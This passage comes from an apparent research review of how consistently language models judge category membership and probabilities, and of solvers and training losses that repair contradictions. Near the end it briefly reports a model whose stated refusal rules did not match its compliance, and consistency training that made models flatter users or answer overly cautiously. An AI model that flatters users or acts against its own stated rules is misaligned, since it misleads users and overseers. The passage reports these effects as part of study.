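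Rewording a question is more informative than repeating it exactly, because some tests make the model choose its most likely word every time, so repetition may not reveal the instability. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly all yes or nearly all no answers to rephrased versions of a question, while weaker ones such as Llama 3.1 came closer to an even split. But even newer models can be unstable when the context changes. *Hey, guess what* compared models' ratings of how likely the same events were with and without a surrounding conversation. Only GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning gave the same rating more than 80 per cent of the time for both typical and unusual events.

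For stated probabilities, *Latent Coherence* has a more exact correction. The test compares a model's direct answer with the one that its other answers imply. For example, the probability that a reported claim is true should equal

P(careful source) × P(true if careful) + P(careless source) × P(true if careless)

The gap between the two is in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so a direct answer of 0.6 and an implied answer of 0.5 are about 0.41 apart. Some of the items came in three wordings. Averaging the three gaps reduces the noise but does not remove it, so the correction subtracts what is left:

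persistent gap² = average of (mean gap for each item)² − σ²/3

where σ is the typical variation between wordings.

Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap before the correction, 0.26, and similar noise, at 0.50 and 0.53. With noise of 0.53, even a perfectly coherent model would have three-wording averages of about 0.31 in size. The persistent gap was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, and only Gemini's was clearly above zero. Asking several times and averaging the answers would probably remove most of GLM's incoherence but not Gemini's. The uncertainty ranges of the two persistent gaps overlap, though, so the difference between the models could be smaller than it looks.

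Averaging can also hide contradictions between individual answers, which matter to a user. In an example from Imel and Qi, a model rates a statement at 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, and independently does the same for the opposite statement. Both averages are 0.5, which is coherent because they add up to 1. But half the time, a single pair of answers adds up to 0.4 or 1.6, so the sum for one pair differs from 1 by 0.3 on average.

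### Scoring a rule against chance

In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave base models the start of a sentence, such as "A golden retriever is a", and treated "'dog' is an acceptable next word" as an event that is either true or false. A rule is a logical formula about several such events. Random answers satisfy some rules more often than others, so the rules that are easier to satisfy by chance need a stricter pass mark, and the researchers built a score that allows for this.

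The chance that "dog" comes next is lower than the chance that it is acceptable, because all the acceptable words share the probability. Richardson and colleagues correct for this by multiplying a word's odds by the effective number of plausible continuations, which they estimate from how widely the model spreads its probability. If there are about 50 plausible continuations, a word with a 2 per cent chance of coming next has about a 50 per cent chance of being acceptable.

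The next step is to list every combination of true and false, multiply the probabilities within each combination, and add up the combinations that satisfy the rule. Computer scientists call this weighted model counting. Transitivity involves three events and so eight combinations, and the only one that breaks the rule has two true premises and a false conclusion. If the probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

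satisfaction = 1 − p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃)

Suppose a model gives 0.8 to "a golden retriever is a dog", 0.8 to "every dog is a mammal" and 0.3 to "a golden retriever is a mammal". The satisfaction is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.552. A model that gave 0.5 to everything would reach 7/8, or 0.875, because seven of the eight combinations satisfy the rule. The final score measures the distance from that chance level:

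score = (satisfaction − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.552 − 0.875) / 0.125 = −2.58

This score is very poor, since a perfect score is 1 and chance is 0. The low score is fair because anyone who gives both premises a probability of 0.8 must give the conclusion at least 0.6.

If the model instead gives 0.8 to all three statements, the satisfaction is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.872 and the score is −0.02, slightly below chance. Yet these degrees are coherent, because the statements could all be true together with probability 0.8 and all be false together with probability 0.2, and then the rule would never be broken.

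The low score comes from multiplying the probabilities, which treats the events as independent. This gives the forbidden combination a probability of 12.8 per cent, although the three probabilities are consistent with it never occurring. Any three equal probabilities between 0.5 and about 0.81 score below chance for the same reason. Richardson and colleagues assumed independence deliberately, because the predictions come from separate queries and the assumption keeps the calculation simple. A low score alone therefore doesn't prove incoherence, and applying the transitivity rule directly to the probabilities is the safer check.

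The researchers took statements from two databases of facts and used GPT-5o-mini to remove ambiguous, obscure or false ones. The table shows the percentage of examples on which the smallest and largest models in each family did better than chance. "Inclusion" means that one category contains another, so if a golden retriever is a dog, it is also a mammal. In the last two columns, exactly one of two statements should be true, such as that a golden retriever is a mammal or a reptile, or that Paris is in France or Germany.

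| Model | Transitivity | Inclusion | Negation | Exclusive categories | Exclusive places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 81.0 | 79.7 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 18.5 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 40.4 | 45.2 | 19.2 | 54.7 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 52.7 | 68.7 | 23.1 | 64.0 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 35.2 | 50.0 | 22.7 | 60.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 76.4 | 82.8 | 17.2 | 58.2 | 9.1 |
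| Qwen3, 14 billion | 56.4 | 64.1 | 20.9 | 65.9 | 12.6 |

All the models did badly on negation, and in every family the largest model satisfied transitivity and inclusion less often than the smallest. Those results held when the researchers adjusted the word probabilities in two other ways, but the figures for places changed. The largest Gemma's figure rose from 23.8 per cent to 44.4 per cent with one adjustment and 59.4 per cent with the other.

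One of the paper's examples suggests why larger models seemed to do worse. After "Satsuma is a type of", the smallest Gemma gave "mandarin" a probability of 0.03 and "fruit" 0.76, for a score of 0.97. The largest gave "mandarin" 0.62 and "fruit" 0.12, for a score of −1.17. The larger model had learned the more specific word, which left less probability for the broader one. This is weak evidence that it would reject the statement that a satsuma is a fruit, and Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

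The small model also passed partly because it rejected the premise. When the researchers also required models to accept every true statement in an example, Gemma's transitivity scores no longer fell with size. The smallest model scored 40.8 per cent and the largest 45.1. The decline also disappeared for Qwen3, but Llama's score still fell from 64.5 per cent for the smallest model to 51.3 for the largest, so the choice of words may not fully explain the decline.

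### Chains of ever broader categories

Researchers can also test the same judgement at successively broader levels of a taxonomy. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) includes experiments, first published in 2021, on how models rate the plausibility of events such as "penguin flies", "bird flies" and "animal flies". As the category broadens, plausibility should rise until the category suits the event best and then fall.

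Porada proposed two measures, which both take three neighbouring estimates a, b and c at a time. Concavity Delta is the average of

(a + c)/2 − b

with negative values counted as zero, so it picks up dips in the middle. Local Extremum Rate is the share of cases in which b is higher than both its neighbours or lower than both. A chain with one peak should have few of these, whereas three random numbers would produce one two-thirds of the time.

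Porada trained RoBERTa, an older language model, to judge how plausible events are. On two sets of events, about half of its estimates were local extremes. Porada then tried a version that gives each event the highest score found for it or any broader version of it. Since fewer broader versions are left at each step up the chain, these scores can only fall or stay level, so the Local Extremum Rate must be zero. This version also agreed better with people, ranking a plausible event above an implausible one about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the original. This supports Porada's view that some of the local extremes were mistakes.

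Both measures can penalize reasonable answers. Suppose a model gives 0.1 to "penguin flies", 0.9 to "bird flies", 0.4 to "animal flies" and 0.3 to "organism flies". The estimates rise and fall as expected, but the Local Extremum Rate is 0.5 because the chain is short and has a legitimate peak. The Concavity Delta is 0.1 because the estimates fall steeply and then level off. A model that gives every event the same estimate gets zero, the best possible score, on both measures.

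The measures also do not detect contradictions in the strict sense. Porada points out that a baby fitting inside a shoebox is plausible but a person fitting inside one is not, even though every baby is a person. Both judgements can be right because something typical of a narrow category may not be typical of a broader one.

### Coarse categories against their parts

If subcategories do not overlap and together make up a broader category, their probabilities must add up to the probability of that category. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) tests whether a model follows this rule by adding up its probabilities for the subcategories and comparing the total with its direct answer about the broader category.

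Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Primitive Consistency in Jev*, made a similar comparison with three sizes of Jev. They used unsafe texts and a hierarchy of twelve kinds of harm, grouped in pairs into six broader kinds. For all six, the probabilities of the two narrower kinds added up, on average, to more than the probability of the broader kind. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model inflates its probabilities when the categories get finer. That follows only if no text belongs to both narrower kinds, because otherwise the sum can coherently exceed the probability of the broader kind.

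The researchers also compared two ways of asking. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) explains that Jev can answer a yes-or-no question with a probability, or spread its probability over a list of options. The researchers asked a yes-or-no question about each category, rescaled the resulting probabilities to add up to 1, and calculated how much probability would have to move between categories to match the multiple-choice answer. A result of zero means that the two agree completely.

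| Size of model | 2 categories | 6 categories | 12 categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 billion | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 4 billion | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 9 billion | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

The disagreement is large, but overlap between categories could again explain some of it. Suppose a text fits two categories and a model gives each one 0.9 when asked about them separately. Rescaling these scores to sum to 1 makes them 0.5 and 0.5, but the model might reasonably give 0.9 and 0.1 on a multiple-choice question about which category fits best.

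Disagreement can also be larger when the labels are finer. Suppose one question yields 0.4 for chair, 0.1 for table and 0.5 for lorry, and another yields 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Furniture gets 0.5 both times, so the coarse check shows no disagreement, but the fine labels differ by 0.3. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* shows that adding up fine labels to get coarse ones can never increase the disagreement. A model that fails a coarse check must therefore disagree on the fine labels too, but passing is only weak evidence of consistency.

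### Sixty million questions about sets

People can disagree about what belongs to an everyday category. Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, avoided such disagreement by listing the members in the question. They asked seven open models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, questions such as whether the set {Hearts, Diamonds, Clubs, Spades} contains "North". They used 22 sets of four words or numbers, in every possible order, and 2,880 ways of asking in English or Python code, for a total of more than 60 million questions.

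The models were right between 94.7 and 99.9 per cent of the time, but their answers sometimes changed with the order of the words, which does not affect membership. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters correctly answered that "East" was not in a set listed as hearts, clubs and spades, but answered that it was when spades came before clubs. The models always gave their most likely answer, so repeating the same prompt would not have revealed the inconsistency.

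Hergert and colleagues tested the effect of similarity by removing a word from a set and asking models whether the set still contained it. For comparison, they also asked about a word from an unrelated set. The table gives the percentage of wrong yes answers for some of the models.

| Model | Removed word | Word from another set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 5.72 | 4.36 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1.54 | 0.59 |
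| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.07 | 0.08 |

All the models except the two 70-billion-parameter Llamas, five of the seven, made more mistakes about the removed word. Similarity may be interfering with a question that has an exact answer, but memory might also explain some of the mistakes. Many of the sets were ones that models readily complete, such as the four suits or the four points of the compass, and a model shown three suits might recall the fourth without judging it similar to the others. The removed words also included some from sets with nothing in common, so the two columns don't compare exactly the same sets.

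With one group of English prompts, however, the models tended to make fewer mistakes overall on sets of related words than on sets of unrelated words. The study is good evidence that the models were unstable on questions with clear answers, but weaker evidence that similarity was the cause.

### Passing without being right

Researchers can include questions whose correct answer is no, so that a model can't pass by always saying yes. The test in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* gives credit for a category only if the model correctly answers one yes question and four no questions. Its strictest measure requires this for the original category and every broader one in the chain. The drawback is that the model fails the whole chain because of one gap in its knowledge, even if its answers don't contradict each other. *Benchmarking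 LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* instead pairs each question with its negation, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.

Numerical tests have a similar loophole. A model that answers 0.5 to every question satisfies the negation rule perfectly, as Imel and Qi note, but its answers are useless.

Consistency checks can't catch a model that is consistently wrong, but contradictions are still a useful warning when the correct answers aren't known. When Xu Liu and colleagues asked Jev whether a text contained made-up content and then whether it was factually correct, a wrong decision had a larger gap between the two answers than a right one 91 per cent of the time.

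Answers with little or no gap can still be wrong. In *Latent Coherence*, the answers with the smallest gaps, at most 0.1 log-odds, still differed from the truth by an average of 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds, depending on the model. Near a probability of 50%, that is an error of about five to ten percentage points.

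## Whether larger models, reasoning or training remove the contradictions

If contradictions come from the readout, the step that turns a model's representations into answers, training the model to use what it already represents should remove them. If they come from similarity itself, they should persist for borderline items, which similarity doesn't clearly place inside or outside a category. Training usually changes the representations as well as the readout, so it is an imperfect test of which explanation is right.

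### Larger models

*When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (Noh, Hong and Kang, 2026) tested d3, a family of models that answer multiple-choice questions about images by giving each option a probability. Asked where a guitar was relative to a dog, the smallest model gave the correct option, "upper left", a probability of 0.98. When that option was merged with another to make "upper left or bottom right", the model gave the merged option only 0.31.

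Across 3,427 merged options, the smallest model, with 0.85 billion parameters, gave a merged option an average of 11.5 percentage points less than it gave the separate options in total. The largest model, with 26 billion parameters, was about thirty times the size, but its average shortfall was still 5.4 points, about half as large.

Larger models followed some rules about categories better than smaller models did, and others worse. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, asked two sizes of Llama 2, an older open model, about statements such as "an albatross is a bird". The 7-billion-parameter model gave opposite answers to a statement and its negation, as consistency requires, 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter model. But on the rule that whatever is not an animal is not a bird,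 the larger model scored 91 per cent and the smaller one 48. Richardson and colleagues also found that larger base models satisfied some taxonomic rules less often, and Sobotka and colleagues found that larger models generalized less well when given the same data.

The best current models give nearly consistent answers to problems they can calculate. In *Latent Coherence*, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the ones their other answers implied by less than two percentage points on average. The gap for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, was three times as large as the gap for Opus, measured in log-odds. However, none of these problems involved category membership.

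Good results on a famous problem can also be misleading. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) asked Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 trials of the original psychology problem and wrongly in all 500 trials of an edited version. A model that reliably applied the conjunction rule would have answered both versions correctly.

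### Reasoning before answering

Calanzone and colleagues also asked the smaller Llama 2 to reason step by step. Its consistency on rules such as "if an albatross is a bird, it is an animal" rose from 45 to 64 per cent, and on negation from 34 to 40 per cent. They asked about each statement separately, so the model could not repeat its earlier answers. It also got many more facts right, which may explain much of the gain. But Llama 2 is far weaker than current reasoning models.

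*Incoherent Values?* (2026) compared how coherent the preferences of GPT-5.4 models were with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning made all three sizes more coherent, especially the smallest, whose coherence rose by 32.9 percentage points. The improvement varied by topic. For Mini, the middle size, coherence rose from 58 to 86 per cent on global politics but only from 29 to 36 per cent on personal freedom.

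Written reasoning doesn't always determine the answer. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) had Qwen3 models compare pairs of things, then checked the choices against the models' own numerical estimates. A model that recalled both numbers and compared them would nearly always make choices that matched its estimates. Reasoning improved consistency, but the models often seemed to choose first and then produce numbers that justified the choice. They also sometimes gave different numbers when the prompt changed.

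A model can justify each of its answers well and still contradict itself when the questions come in separate conversations. The AI judges that Liao and colleagues tested, for instance, contradicted themselves mostly between separate calls.

*Latent Coherence* used separate calls throughout and found no benefit from longer reasoning. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens per answer, while three less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200. Hard questions might require more reasoning and also cause more contradictions, which could hide a benefit. But when the researchers compared different wordings of the same question, longer reasoning still was not associated with smaller gaps between the answers. All seven models reasoned before answering, so these results don't show what would happen if they answered immediately.

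More reasoning may reduce instability a little. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measured how much models' errors varied from one attempt to the next. Larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced this variability in all but one model. Averaging several answers reduced it too, but did not correct errors the model made every time.

None of these studies compared a current model's answers with reasoning on and off when asking about category membership in separate conversations. This leaves open whether reasoning would stop such a model from contradicting itself about car seats.

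### Choosing the most probable consistent answers

Another approach is to repair the answers afterwards, without changing the model. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to "a car seat is a chair", 0.8 to "every chair is furniture" and 0.3 to "a car seat is furniture". With a threshold of 0.5, it answers yes, yes and no. A program called a solver can look for the most probable set of answers that don't contradict each other. It scores each set by multiplying the probabilities of its answers. These are the four highest scores out of eight.

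| Car seat is a chair | Every chair is furniture | Car seat is furniture | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 (contradictory) |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.126 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 |

The solver rejects the first row and chooses the second, which classifies the car seat as furniture. If the model had given "a car seat is furniture" only 0.15, the second row would score 0.108 and the third 0.153. The solver would then choose the third row, which classifies the car seat as not furniture and rejects the claim that every chair is furniture. This is arguably the better repair.

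*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar method to Macaw, a question-answering model. A solver added up penalties for changing answers and breaking rules, then chose the set of answers with the lowest total. The paper used 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", and 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants. Macaw output "yes" far too often, even for "a poodle is a bathroom". The solver raised Macaw's F1 score, which penalizes both false yeses and missed truths, from 69.3 to 85.8 out of 100.

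For example, Macaw answered that a pine is a plant and also that it is a vertebrate. The solver changed the vertebrate answer, because changing the plant answer would have conflicted with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree.

Kassner and colleagues had to supply the rules. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) instead used a second model to judge whether one answer implied or contradicted another. Its system, ConCoRD, multiplies the score of any set of answers that breaks a relation by 1 minus the second model's confidence in that relation. In the car seat example, a confidence of 0.9 would reduce the contradictory row's score from 0.504 to 0.050, so the solver would reject it. With a confidence of 0.5, the row would score 0.252 and still win. On the BeliefBank data, ConCoRD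 raised Macaw's F1 from 0.83 to 0.91 and its consistency from 0.84 to 0.92.

*Language Models with Rationality* (2023) built a graph of statements and rules, each with its own confidence, and used an exact solver to find the most probable set of answers.

Calanzone and colleagues point out that a solver can make answers consistent only within the batch it receives. The same statement may get a different answer in another batch. The solver also leaves the model unchanged, so a successful repair doesn't show whether similarity or the readout caused the contradiction.

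### Training on the rules

Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which is usually larger the more the model's answers differ from the correct ones. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, turned logical rules into losses, so that a model could also learn from the relations between its answers. Calanzone and colleagues calculate how well the answers satisfy a rule by multiplying probabilities, as Richardson and colleagues do, and use the negative logarithm of the result as the loss. For "if A, then B" this gives

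loss = −ln[1 − P(A) × (1 − P(B))]

Suppose a model gives 0.9 to "a daffodil is a flower" and 0.3 to "a daffodil is mortal". The loss is −ln 0.37, or 0.99. Raising the second probability to 0.9 reduces it to 0.09. But lowering the first to 0.1 reduces it to 0.07, so the model could satisfy the rule by denying that daffodils are flowers. To prevent this, the researchers also tell the model which premises are true. For a true premise the loss becomes

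loss = −ln[P(A) × P(B)]

which is 1.31 for the original probabilities and 3.51 if the model denies the premise.

They trained the smaller Llama 2 on BeliefBank facts that mostly served as premises, then tested it on facts that appeared only as conclusions. For comparison, they trained another version in the ordinary way on both kinds of facts. In the table, 1 is a perfect score.

| Training | Facts (F1) | If A, then B | Negation |
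| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Facts only | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Negation rule | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| "If A, then B" rule | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Both rules together | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Training on both rules together worked well, but training on one did not teach the model the other. The model that learned "if A, then B" gave a statement and its negation the same answer 99 per cent of the time, so its near-perfect score on that rule would be a poor measure of how often it contradicts itself in general.

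The advantage of the rule-based loss over ordinary training also depends on how many facts are available. When the researchers trained Macaw on 75 per cent of the facts, both methods had a consistency of 0.98, and ordinary training had a slightly higher F1 score.

### Categories outside the training data

Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 on facts about six categories, including dogs, mammals and boats, and tested it on 432 new, narrower categories within them. Consistency rose from 0.63 to 0.80 on "if A, then B" and from 0.26 to 0.42 on negation, but fell from 0.84 to 0.59 on the reversed form of "if A, then B".

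But the researchers tested only properties that the narrower category shared with the broader one. A model that assumed every member of a category has all the category's properties would have done well, even if it concluded that penguins fly. Calanzone and colleagues think similarity between the training and test facts improved the BeliefBank results. They expect, for example, that a model trained on facts about albatrosses will also infer that cockerels can fly. If so, similarity can help a model answer consistently about new cases as well as cause contradictions.

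Rewarding consistency across similar questions gives smaller gains. *CC-LEARN* (2025) trained models on groups of six related questions, and the share of groups in which the models answered at least five correctly rose by about 3 to 8 percentage points.

Noh and colleagues trained the d3 models to give an event the same probability however the options are grouped. For each question, they set target probabilities by mixing the untrained model's answer with the correct one. If the targets for A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the target for "A or B" is 0.8. If they remove C, the targets for A and B become 0.625 and 0.375. Training rewards the model for matching these targets.

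In the smallest model, the average mismatch between the original and regrouped answers fell from 14.8 to 5.8 points, and accuracy rose from 60.8 to 67.1 per cent. Ordinary training on correct answers raised accuracy almost as much but increased the mismatch to 19.3 points. Consistency also improved when the merged options were worded in new ways.

Noh and colleagues kept the final readout fixed and trained the layers before it, which removed most of the incoherence. The earlier layers may still have contained a correct judgement that later ones lost, but the improvement from training is not enough to show that the readout was at fault.

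Similarity may have affected the scores before training. In the smallest model, a merged option's score was closer to the average of its members' scores than to their sum. A model would produce this pattern if it compared the image with a blend of the two options, but Noh and colleagues did not test whether this model does so.

### What happens on borderline items

No study here has tested borderline items separately, before or after training, so the main prediction of the similarity view remains untested. BeliefBank consists mostly of clear statements, such as "an albatross is a bird", and the other experiments don't separate clear category members from borderline ones.

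Noh and colleagues found serious underestimates of merged options about as often on questions that the smallest model had answered correctly (32 per cent) as on those it had got wrong (29 per cent). So the incoherence was not concentrated on questions the model found difficult. This is only a hint about doubtful cases, because whether a model answers correctly doesn't establish whether a case is clear or doubtful.

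The loss that Calanzone and colleagues use could also hide the problem. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to "a bookend is furniture" and 0.5 to its negation. These probabilities are coherent and perhaps sensible. But the loss for the negation rule treats the two answers as independent, so it is

−ln(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.69

With 0.99 and 0.01 it would be only 0.02. Training would therefore push the model towards a confident answer about bookends, even without a good reason for one. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence can bias what a model learns. Noh and colleagues' targets largely avoid this, because 70 per cent of each target comes from the untrained model's probabilities.

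A better test would be to train a model only on clear items, then measure contradictions on clear and borderline items it had not seen. If contradictions disappeared on the clear items but persisted on the borderline ones, that would support the similarity view.

### When consistency spreads a mistake

Forcing answers to agree can make more of them wrong. Suppose a model answers with strength 0.9 that a whale is a fish, and correctly answers with strength 0.7 that it has no gills. A solver enforces the rule that all fish have gills by changing the answers with the lowest total strength. It changes the second answer, so both are now wrong. Repair works best when a wrong answer conflicts with several right ones. If the solver also enforced the rule that all fish can breathe underwater, and the model correctly answered with strength 0.6 that a whale can't, keeping the first answer would mean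 changing two answers with a total strength of 1.3. The solver would then correct the first answer instead.

Kassner and colleagues saw mistakes spread in practice. Macaw correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but the solver reversed that answer because rats have tails, catch mice and share other features with cats. Using the dataset's own rules did not prevent the problem either. When Mitchell and colleagues gave the solver these rules instead of estimated ones, the smaller Macaw's consistency rose slightly, to 0.93, but its F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.86.

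Correcting some of a model's answers can also improve others. In one BeliefBank experiment, a person fixed an average of six wrong answers early on, and the final F1 and consistency were each two points higher than those fixes alone could explain.

Contradictions can show which answers may be inaccurate. *Latent Coherence* measured the gap between a model's direct answer and the probability implied by its other answers. Answers with large gaps had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of answers with small gaps. Which answer to change depends on the model. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the implied probability was closer to the truth in 64 per cent of the cases with large gaps. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer was more accurate on average. Training every model to favour the same type of answer would therefore improve some models and harm others.

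Some training methods can resolve a contradiction by changing either side of it. *Self-CTRL* (2026), for example, trains models to make their stated rules match their behaviour. If a model says it would refuse a request but then complies, training may teach it to refuse or to state a looser rule. Either change would make the model consistent, but the two are not equally safe.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train directly for consistency, because it is often easier to say how two answers should relate than to supply the right answers. They accept that a model might learn to avoid contradictions by giving overly cautious answers, and they cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more inclined to flatter users. To address these problems, they propose rewarding accuracy and helpfulness as well.

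If training removes the contradictions but leaves the mistakes, developers lose a sign that some answers are wrong. When a solver repairs the answers instead, developers can keep the originals and check where they disagreed.
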